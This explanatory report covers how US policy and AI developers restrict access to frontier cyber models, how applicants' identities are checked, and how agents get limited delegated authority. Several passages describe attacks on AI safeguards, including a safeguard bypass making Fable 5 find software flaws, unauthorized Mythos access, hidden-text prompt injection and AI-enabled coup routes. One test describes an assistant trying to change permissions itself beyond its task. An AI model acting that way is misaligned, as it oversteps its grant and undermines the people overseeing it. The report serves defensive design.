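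Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days. The signed order gives the 30-day period to the government and lets the partners in afterward, although the article describes certain critical infrastructure operators as sharing that period. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a company that isn't on the list might wait another week or another year.

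The order gives no criteria for choosing the partners, only a purpose: "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for members of Congress, uses critical infrastructure companies as its example of partners. A bank, a cloud provider and a maker of antivirus software could all claim to serve the order's purpose, but the order gives no way to choose among them if there is room for only one.

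A separate part of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators (such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities) get cybersecurity tools. These tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order doesn't connect this instruction to the selection of trusted partners, so a rural hospital can't tell from the order whether it may apply to become a trusted partner.

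A rejected applicant can't rely on the order in court either. Like most executive orders, it ends with a clause under which it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

The order's reasons are about national security. According to the order, advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises security concerns that agencies need to handle together, and the government should work with companies to harden their systems. Giving defenders a head start fits this aim well. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations, it's better for the power companies to fix them before criminals can use the same model. This supports giving some organisations early access, but it doesn't show why the rules for choosing them should be secret.

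### How voluntary is it?

The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and states that it does not create mandatory licensing for AI models. According to a legal commentary on Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a statute, and the order cites none.

Events soon cast doubt on whether the programme was voluntary. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that temporarily took Anthropic's newest models off the market. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats the export controls as an implicit threat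 to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the programme amounted to involuntary preapproval.

The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve releases, that participation is voluntary and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models, according to *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, Income Magazine's Romanian summary of the CNBC report. The two accounts could both be true. OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse a request but preferred not to, two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor.

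It is less clear who picks the individual partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was participating. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, goes further and describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. In July, two anonymous sources told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations got access. On that basis, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists now needed government approval. Under the order's wording, developers and the government select partners together, which could mean anything from developers notifying the government as a courtesy to the government holding a veto.

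A company that wants to be on the list needs to know whom to ask and what would count in its favour, and the developer's freedom to refuse hardly matters to it. Membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, which also found that people outside the administration didn't understand the programme. OpenAI, which had a place in the process, said it didn't believe that this kind of government access process "should become the long-term default".

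### The unpublished framework

The detailed framework might have answered these questions, and the administration finished it by the 1 August deadline. But two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

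Stan (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the framework with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Large developers could therefore prepare for the review, while small ones had to guess what it involved.

In a letter of 9 September led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute signed alongside Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, with which they rarely agree on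 regulation.

The letter concedes that the government may have good reasons to withhold some portions, and that seems right. A developer that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a full list of partners would help a thief choose the one with the weakest security. But neither problem arises from publishing what sort of organisation can apply, whom to write to and how long to expect to wait.

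### The UK's testers

The administration explained itself a little more in September, during a dispute over the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before release, with the developers' agreement. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

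AISI hadn't received Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, so it isn't certain that the request was the reason. The company had said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account on enikos.gr. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it wasn't cut off from all models.

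*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration then changed its mind and developers could again give AISI early access.

AISI is an excellent applicant on almost any ground except nationality. Testing models is its official duty, it belongs to an allied government, and it has done the work for years. The official's explanation doesn't suggest that anyone doubted its qualifications. The explanation concerns who should go first, and it has some force if the US can fix its own systems during the wait. But AISI might also have found a danger that the American testers missed, in which case the wait would have delayed the fix. People had to learn the policy from Politico. A published rule with a fixed waiting period would have avoided that and at least let AISI plan its work.

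### Limits on executives and officials

The people who run an access scheme meant to keep a powerful model away from extortionists can use the model themselves without applying. They usually get access before anyone else, and often with fewer safeguards.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that limiting powerful AI to a small group is dangerous in itself. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power illegally has needed the help of many others, such as soldiers and civil servants. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do their work would weaken this check. The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. AI systems that replace human staff could be loyal to one leader, someone could build a secret loyalty into a widely used system, or a small group could have exclusive access to capabilities far beyond anyone else's. The paper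 recommends rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups.

A list of trusted partners most directly affects exclusive access. For up to 30 days, the developer and the US government may be the only ones with a covered model, and then they choose who else gets access. The order subjects the government's access to "appropriate" requirements on use and insider risk, so its drafters evidently saw that officials need limits too. But the order doesn't specify those requirements, and if the framework does, the public can't read them.

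In a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress article, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, without telling anyone. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The article has no evidence that either has happened, and its author, Adam Conner, is a persistent critic of the programme who also wrote the October analysis. But his concern applies whatever this president's motives are, because under secret rules outsiders might be unable to tell an honest selection from a corrupt one for months.

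The coup scenario is speculative, because it depends on AI systems that can replace large numbers of people in armies and ministries, and no such coup has taken place. But the precautions are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. Companies already take a similar precaution when they stop finance directors from approving their own expenses, even though they don't assume that most directors would steal.

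For AI, this would mean that the chief executive's requests go through the same logs and limits as everyone else's. Her duty to run the company doesn't require her to use a hacking model on a competitor. Particularly dangerous uses could need a second person's approval, but this only helps if the executive can't fire that person for refusing. Likewise, having officials decide which companies get access only helps if the minister can't fire them for refusing.

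Administration representatives met in December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed an AI accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls the White House described are meant to stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. They could have helped in a case like the Medicare portal, but would do less about an executive who tells a model to do exactly what he wants, unless the auditor also looks at who gave the instructions.

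This argument is in tension with the case for restricting access at all. Each additional group with a hacking model adds a place from which someone could steal or misuse it, but leaving groups out makes the remaining holders more powerful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's remedy doesn't require giving the model to everyone, because a few holders can check each other if they are independent. Five companies that all need the same official's approval to stay on the access list are a weaker check than two companies without that shared dependence.

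### A test for a fair scheme

Suppose the technician at the county water utility wants to use a restricted model to look for flaws in the utility's pump controls. A fair scheme would give her published criteria, a route for small applicants, reasons for any refusal, a way to appeal, and an expiry date.

An applicant should be able to read the criteria and roughly predict the outcome. The criteria might require that the applicant oper​ates a public water system, names one person responsible for its security, and tests only its own equipment. The scheme's methods for detecting impostors can stay secret. Executive Order 14409 does not meet this standard of predictability.

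Criteria that look neutral can still exclude a small water utility if the evidence they require is expensive. A large bank can easily pay for an outside security audit, but the utility may not have the money. The scheme could instead accept an entry in an official register of water systems, or let an association of utilities apply for its members, though the association would then need fair rules of its own. Reserving some places or staff time for small applicants would keep large banks from taking them all.

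If an applicant from a utility is turned down, what she can do next depends on the reasons she is given. If she is told "we couldn't confirm that you work for the utility", she can fix the problem with a phone call, whereas "not at this time" leaves her nothing to correct. Occasionally the reason will be secret, for example because an intelligence agency suspects someone on her staff. A reviewer with a security clearance could then examine the reason on her behalf, which is less satisfactory than seeing it herself but better than no review.

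An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and has the power to reverse it. For a private programme, this could be an outside panel. Where the government restricts a model, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee access to the courts. Appeals should also be quick, because a decision that takes two months comes too late if the head start lasts only one.

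Her access should expire unless she renews it, because she may move to a job without the duty that qualified her. The restriction on the model should also expire. The White House left open models, which anyone can download and run, outside its framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI claimed that its open model Kimi K3 came close to the American models that the government had just been restricting. If that is roughly true, an extortionist could soon have a comparable model without applying, while the technician was still waiting for a reply.

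## Checking that a credential is real and still valid

A technician at a county water utility might meet every published criterion for a restricted model, but the developer can't rely on her application alone, because an extortionist could name the same utility on the form. The developer therefore has to establish who the applicant is, confirm that she works for the utility, and tie her identity and job to the account she will use. It also needs to know what she plans to do with the model and notice when she changes jobs.

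If an applicant claims to be a technician at a utility, a call to the utility can confirm that it employs a technician of that name, but not that the applicant is that person.

### Proving who the applicant is

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-63A-4; Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this first step *identity proofing* and divides it into three stages. *Resolution* means collecting enough evidence to single out one person, since two people may share a name but not a passport number. *Validation* means confirming that the documents are genuine and accurate. *Verification* means confirming that the applicant is the person the documents describe, so someone using a stolen passport should fail this stage even though the passport passes validation.

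The guidelines grade evidence as fair, strong or superior. A bank account can count as fair evidence, because banks have to identify their customers. Strong evidence needs a photo or another biometric, and an outside body must oversee its issuer. Superior evidence also carries the issuer's digital signature. The guidelines define three identity assurance levels (IALs), and NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* lists their requirements.

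| Level | Evidence | How the check happens | What it aims to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of any grade | Remotely or in person | Automated mass sign-ups, invented people, use of leaked personal details |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, or two strong, or one superior | Remotely or in person, with stricter proof that the applicant owns the documents | Basic forgeries, stolen documents, attacks on a chosen victim |
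| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | At a controlled site, with a trained agent present or on video, who also takes a biometric sample | Advanced forgeries, and people who later deny that they enrolled |

IAL3 provides more confidence than IAL2 because a trained person watches the applicant on equipment the applicant doesn't control, not because it requires more documents.

IAL1 seems too weak for access to a model that can break into computer systems. It mainly stops people who want thousands of accounts, and a determined extortionist needs only one. IAL3 would stop more impostors, but a technician in a rural county might have to drive for hours to reach a site. IAL2 is a reasonable compromise, and an applicant can meet it without face recognition by returning a code mailed to an address the checker has confirmed. An attacker can't easily intercept thousands of letters, though NIST warns that a family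 member could intercept one.

Successful identity proofing doesn't show that someone should get access. An extortionist with a valid passport can pass at IAL3, the highest identity assurance level, under his own name. Temoshok and colleagues' guidelines don't cover decisions about entitlement.

### Confirming the job or licence

Only the utility knows whether it still employs the technician, and only a licensing board knows whether it has suspended a licence. The developer should contact them using details it finds itself, because an impostor could put a friend's phone number on the form.

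A digital signature can replace a phone call to the issuer. The issuer signs a record with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the applicant changes even one letter of the record, the check fails.

Signing the whole record as one block would force her to show all of it, including her home address and date of birth. A technique called *selective disclosure* avoids this. Suppose a state board licenses water-system operators and issues the licence to the technician's phone:

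1. For each fact on the licence, the board adds a long random number and runs the two through a *hash function*, which produces a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse.
2. The board signs the list of fingerprints and gives her the signed list, the facts and the random numbers.
3. She sends the developer the signed list, one fact ("licensed water operator") and the random number that goes with it.
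4. The developer computes the fingerprint from that fact and number, and checks that it is on the signed list.

The developer learns nothing from the other fingerprints. The random numbers are necessary because some facts have few possible values. Without them, the developer could compute a fingerprint for every birth date in the past century, fewer than 40,000, and see which one matched.

A thief who copied these files could still present them as his own. To prevent this, the board includes a public key in the signed list and keeps the matching private key in the holder's phone. The developer sends a new random number, and the phone signs it after the holder unlocks the phone. At IAL2, NIST accepts this kind of proof for superior evidence, with the applicant unlocking the credential locally and presenting a "cryptographically verifiable attribute bundle".

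Selective disclosure only partly protects a licence holder's privacy. The developer will usually still need her name to match the licence to her identity check. If she shows the same signed list to two companies, they can compare records and tell that it was the same person, unless the licensing board gives her a batch of single-use copies.

The signature also proves only what the board believed on the day it signed. If the board suspended her licence last week, the old signature will still pass verification. The developer can ask the board about her, which tells the board where she is applying, or check a published list of cancelled credentials. The board could also issue credentials that expire after a month and not renew them for suspended operators.

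### The account, the use and the end of the job

Once the developer accepts a user's identity and job, it has to *bind* them to an account by registering something that only she can sign in with. Otherwise she could pass every check and then sell her password. If she registers her device in a later session, somebody else might turn up in her place, so NIST requires the checker to confirm that it is the same person, using a code from the first session or a biometric comparison.

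Intended use is the hardest of these facts to check, since an extortionist can describe his plans as maintenance. Asking about it still gives the developer something to compare with the applicant's later activity, and it tells an honest applicant where the limits are. Sometimes the developer can test part of the answer. An applicant who wants to scan the utility's website could prove she controls it by placing a code there, as site owners already do to obtain security certificates. That doesn't work as well for a pump controller that has no connection to the internet.

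When the technician leaves, the utility will know at once, but it has no particular reason to tell an AI developer. It's simpler if she signs in through an account that the utility runs, because closing that account also ends her access to the model. For someone who applied alone, the developer has to recheck on a schedule. If it rechecks once a year and people leave jobs evenly through the year, a former employee keeps access for about six months on average. With monthly checks, that falls to about two weeks. (Cancelling the tokens that her agent holds is separate work.)

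### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its version of these checks on 5 February 2026, together with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), blocking requests that could come from either a defender or an attacker had hindered legitimate work, so the company proposed blocking fewer requests from people it had reason to trust. Trusted users still couldn't steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization. Security teams that wanted more permissive models could only express interest in an invitation-only programme.

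By late 2026 the programme had become Daybreak Access, with two tiers called Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on some of its general models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Red adds models built for cybersecurity and allows offensive work, such as developing exploits, on systems the user has permission to test. The most advanced of these cybersecurity models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval even for Red users.

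An individual can apply only for Blue, and must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key that follows the FIDO2 standard. The key holds a secret that never leaves it and signs each login for one website, so a fake login page can't capture anything reusable. OpenAI doesn't accept passkeys that sync between devices instead, and it turns off sign-in by password, email code and text message. Someone who loses her keys and recovery codes may therefore lose the account permanently.

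OpenAI checks the plan and the security key before it asks for identity documents, so applicants who would fail on those grounds don't have to submit them first. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to meet the same requirements or lose access. This was a kind of recheck, but only of account security, so a user who had since left her security job could pass it by buying a key.

Organisations apply separately. OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities, the work they want to do, and the workspace they plan to use. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, access is off by default. An administrator turns it on for particular people or projects, and users then have to enable it for the work at hand. The water technician could therefore keep ordinary safeguards while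 drafting an email and reduce them only while examining pump software.

OpenAI forbids customers to put Daybreak into customer-facing products or pass it to third parties, because people OpenAI hasn't vetted could then use an approved customer's access. If an approved firm built a public scanning tool on Daybreak, for example, the tool would be a confused deputy, using the firm's access on behalf of anyone who could type into it.

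A strict ban would exclude organisations that rely on outside security firms, as a small utility probably does. OpenAI addresses this with a separate partner programme, which it expanded in August to include consultancies such as Accenture and security companies such as CrowdStrike. Approved partners may use the models to serve customers, but according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), only the partner has access to the underlying models. The technician could hire one of these firms and receive its findings without becoming a Daybreak user.

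### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic has a similar scheme. It has had three levels of access since October, up from one, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for | Limits on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, on some general models | Administrators choose the users |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | Authorized attacks and exploit development, with special models | Administrators choose the users |
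| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No default limit |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorized attacks and exploit development | 75 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

The water technician probably wants Defense Access. Anthropic grants Specialized Access only after a review with the US government, and says that running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for it.

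For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence that it can check with someone other than the applicant. A testing firm can point to its entry in a recognised directory, an accreditation, or a public credit for finding a flaw. A screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, so a start-up's founders can't rely on security titles they gave themselves. A smaller firm without those credentials can use a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent client work. A newly founded firm that needs this route has to wait until its registration is a year old.

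For other requirements, Anthropic relies on the applicant's word. Red Team applicants have to attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic's software can enforce some of the rest. In its developer console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, and Red Team workspaces can't use API keys, the long passwords that programs use to sign in. An outsider would find it much harder to verify that a firm checks its employees' backgrounds.

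Anthropic's identity check is also less private than selective disclosure. Anthropic requires a physical government photo ID and doesn't accept mobile driver's licences or employee badges. An individual applicant may also have to take a live selfie. A driver's licence would probably count as one piece of strong evidence on NIST's scale, which is enough to meet the document requirement for IAL1 but not for IAL2. A selfie helps show that the licence belongs to the applicant, but it doesn't replace the second document that IAL2 requires.

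Like OpenAI, Anthropic separates a firm's own security work from work for its clients. In October it was taking applications only from firms whose staff use the model and hand over finished results. It has since opened applications for some defensive products, provided customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

Under an October version of its rules, Anthropic may also refuse an organisation because of the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A passport or licence would not reveal these pressures on the applicant.

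### The rule that nobody could check

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the directive came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

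Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It couldn't have determined nationality from the data that most online services hold. An internet address suggests where someone is, and a payment card suggests where she banks, but a Canadian working in Ohio may have an Ohio address and an Ohio bank. A US driver's licence doesn't prove nationality either, since states also issue them to foreigners.

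Fable 5 was open to the general public, so Anthropic unsurprisingly didn't know its users' nationalities. Mythos 5 also became unavailable, even though only a small number of Project Glasswing partners had access to it. A developer may know that a bank is American without knowing which of its engineers are American.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

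The checks on users don't seem to have changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes no new check of identity or nationality. It attributes the order to a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and reported that it blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse.

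That was probably the better fix, because the trick would have worked just as well for an American. But the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also argued that the trick exposed nothing special, because every other model it tested could produce the same exploit. This is the company's own account of a dispute in which it had a lot at stake.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to evaluate whether they need controls on the nationality of their AI users. A developer preparing for another such order would have to collect every user's nationality in advance. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and asking them all to upload a passport in case a government wants to exclude some of them seems hard to justify. A signed credential that proved only citizenship would reveal much less than a passport,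 but few people have one, and anyone without it would be excluded along with foreigners when the order took effect.

### The contractor and the lucky guess

Anthropic's problem in June was a missing fact about its users. In April, a small group had reportedly gained access to the original Mythos model without approval.

According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source, who supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor or was one himself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relays that the group combined his access with a guess about where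 Anthropic kept the model online. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

If this description is right, better identity proofing wouldn't have helped, because the contractor was presumably a real person with a real job and a valid login. The system seems not to have checked whether that job entitled him to use this model. Not knowing the model's location may have kept other contractors out, but a location is hard to keep secret because anyone who guesses it can pass it on. Checking his account against an approved list at the model would have blocked him even if he had the right address.

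Tying the account more closely to its holder might have helped a little. A hardware key stops a stranger who has bought a password, but a contractor who wants to share his access can plug in the key himself and let his friends use the account. The developer would then have to notice that several people were using it.

The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, not attacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies in the programme. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but that is a guess, since the reports show only that a few hobbyists gained access.

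### How many honest people a check turns away

Even a good check makes mistakes, and when nearly all applicants are honest, most of the people it rejects will be honest. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted model and 100 of them are malicious. A check that catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others will reject 95 malicious applicants and 4,995 honest ones.

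The check rejects 95 of the 100 malicious applicants and admits 5. It also rejects 5% of the 99,900 legitimate applicants, or 4,995 people. Fewer than 2% of the 5,090 people it rejects are malicious, so a rejection is very weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

The effect of a second check depends on how the developer combines it with the first. The table is based on the assumption that all checks have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

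| Rule for admission | Malicious applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one check | 5 | 4,995 |
| Pass both of two checks | 0.25 | 9,740 |
| Pass either of two checks | 9.75 | 250 |
| Pass at least two of three checks | 0.7 | 724 |

Requiring both checks cuts the malicious admissions from five per round to an average of one in every four rounds of this size, but the second check also rejects 5% of the 94,905 legitimate people who passed the first. Using the second check as an appeal instead admits 95% of the people whom the first check wrongly rejected, along with about five more malicious people.

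The last rule improves both figures. It also takes less work than it seems to, because only the roughly 9,500 people with one pass and one failure would need the third check.

Real checks are rarely independent. The five malicious applicants who pass the first check may have excellent forged passports, and a second look at the same passports will probably miss them too. In the worst case, the developer still admits all five and turns away 9,740 honest people. A call to the employer is a better second check because a forged passport doesn't help an applicant pass it. Neither check would catch someone like the Mythos contractor, whose identity and job were presumably real.

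Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to an honest person who sent the wrong document. But if a malicious applicant had an independent 5% chance each time, ten attempts would give him about a 40% chance of getting in. The developer therefore has to track earlier attempts, which means keeping some information about people it rejected.

### What the checks cost in privacy

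In the example, 99,900 honest people hand over identity documents so that the developer can catch 95 malicious ones, or about 1,050 honest people for each one caught. That may be worthwhile for a model that could help someone shut down a city's water supply, but it would not be for a feature that does little harm when misused.

Collecting identity documents also creates a risk that they will be stolen. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, stores the IDs and selfies on its own systems for as long as Anthropic specifies. A break-in at Persona might therefore expose users' passports, though one at Anthropic shouldn't. When Anthropic introduced the check in April, some users worried about how the companies would store and use their data, according to TechRadar.

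The water utility's prompts may be more sensitive than the passports, because a technician who uses the model to examine pump controls will produce a record of unfixed flaws. Anthropic requires most participants in its programme to let it retain data so that it can detect misuse. Organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones store the data in systems they control.

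A developer can reduce these drawbacks without giving up the checks. It can keep the result and date of an identity check but delete the passport image, and reserve the most intrusive checks for the most dangerous tier. Calling the employer avoids collecting a second document, but it reveals that the applicant applied. The water technician won't mind that, but a bank employee who looks for software flaws in her spare time might.

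## Giving an agent less authority than the person it acts for

Dana's firm has checked who she is and approved her to use the assistant. The firm's order system must still identify who is making each request, and there are three ways to do this. The assistant can sign in as Dana with her password. It can present a token that identifies it as Dana, so she doesn't have to share her password. Or it can sign in under its own identity and show that Dana has delegated some of her authority to it.

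### What the log shows afterwards

At 10:42 one morning, the quantity on the pump order changes from 40 to 36. A week later, the other four pumps arrive on a second truck, the warehouse turns them away, and Dana's manager wants to know who changed the order.

If the assistant used Dana's password, the log contains only her name. The entry would look the same whether she made the change herself and blamed the assistant or the assistant made it without her knowledge. So the manager can't hold Dana responsible, and she can't clear herself. The log lacks what security specialists call *non-repudiation*, which is evidence strong enough that whoever did something can't credibly deny it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of the agency's identity specialists, reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. It warns that this creates gaps in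 accountability, particularly in fields such as finance and health care, where people need to prove who did what.

To cut the assistant off, the firm would also have to change Dana's password.

An assistant that runs on Dana's laptop under her user account can open whatever she has already signed in to, even if she never tells it her password. NIST counts this as impersonation too, and suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where they can execute code.

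A token that impersonates Dana is safer than her password. The firm can limit it to the order system, let it expire after an hour and cancel it without locking her out. But the order system still records the assistant's actions under Dana's name. The server that issued the token may have recorded giving it to the assistant at 10:40, and an investigator could compare that time with the order system's entries. If Dana was also working on orders that morning, though, the times won't reliably show whether she or the assistant made a particular change.

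With delegation, the log records that the assistant made the change on Dana's behalf and which grant allowed it. The manager can then look up what Dana agreed to. NIST recommends this arrangement, in which agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating them.

| Arrangement | Entry in the order system's log | Can the firm cut off only the assistant? | Can a data owner refuse agents? |
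|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Dana | No | No, because the assistant looks like Dana |
| Token that impersonates Dana | Dana | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Delegation | The assistant, for Dana, under a numbered grant | Yes | Yes |

Even the delegation entry doesn't show why the assistant made the change. If hidden text on the supplier's page led the assistant to make it, the entry would look the same as if Dana had asked for it. The manager can find the discrepancy only by comparing the entry with a record of what Dana approved.

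A firm can require delegation on its own systems, but a shop or bank has little control over the agents its customers bring. NIST notes that a business may be unable to tell a customer from her agent if she has given it her password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the security keys that OpenAI requires, is looking at ways to issue agents their own authenticators, linked to their users, but the work is at an early stage. NIST's specialists expect people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. That seems right, since typing a password into a chat window takes a few seconds.

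### Delegation step by step

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who manages AI products, describes his team's test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company software. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Although the assistant was not under attack and nobody had told it to change the permissions, it tried to do so itself instead of filing the request it was supposed to file.

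Vuppala's answer is to delegate one task to the agent and have the application refuse everything else. For Dana's order, that would work as follows:

1. Dana signs in to the firm's identity service, and the assistant signs in separately with its own credential.
2. The firm's software shows Dana what the assistant wants to do, which is to read the pump order and propose a new quantity for one line. She confirms.
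3. The assistant sends the firm's authorization server two tokens, one identifying Dana and one identifying itself, and asks for a new token that identifies both.
4. It limits the new token to one action on one resource, here proposing a change to the pump order. (It gets a separate token for reading the order.)
5. The order system compares the token with what the assistant is trying to do, and refuses anything that doesn't match.
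6. The token expires when the assistant has used it, or after an hour if it hasn't.

Simplified, the token from steps 3 and 4 looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "order-assistant" },
  "aud": "order-system",
  "exp": "11:30",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "purchase-order",
    "identifier": "pump-order",
    "actions": ["propose-line-change"]
  }]
}
```

The first line identifies the subject, Dana, and the second identifies the actor, her assistant. "Aud" is the audience, the only system that should accept the token, and "exp" is the expiry time. The authorization server signs the token, so the assistant can't edit it.

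The subject and actor lines come from OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an extension of the standard that Drift used to connect to Salesforce. Token Exchange also lets a server issue impersonation tokens, which have no actor, so a firm that has adopted it still has to check which kind its server issues.

The last part of the token comes from another extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). Ordinary OAuth tokens carry *scopes*, short labels such as "orders.write", which might cover every order and every kind of change. A rich request instead specifies the action and resource, and for a payment can include the amount and payee. As Biometric Update points out, neither extension determines what Dana may delegate. Her firm has to decide that, and the order system has to enforce it.

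Dana's confirmation in step 2 is useful only if the assistant couldn't have given it. If the assistant controls her browser, it may be able to click "approve" itself. Vuppala thinks a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a biometric check. The record should also include exactly what Dana saw, because otherwise nobody can tell what she approved.

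Confirmation also becomes useless if the agent asks for it too often. Attackers who have stolen a password sometimes send the victim one login prompt after another until she approves one to make them stop. NIST expects people to form the same habit with agents that prompt them too often. If Dana's assistant handles 20 tasks a day and needs three tokens for each, a separate prompt for each token would interrupt her 60 times. Confirming each task's whole plan once, as in the list above, would cut that to 20. NIST also warns that an agent that can ask its user questions may ask for her password, which would bring back the shared login.

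The check in step 5 should include who is presenting the token. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, which is why thieves could use Drift's tokens. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties the token to a private key, which the assistant keeps and uses to sign each request. Someone who copies the token from a log file can't use it without the key. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the assistant, because the assistant signs every request it sends.

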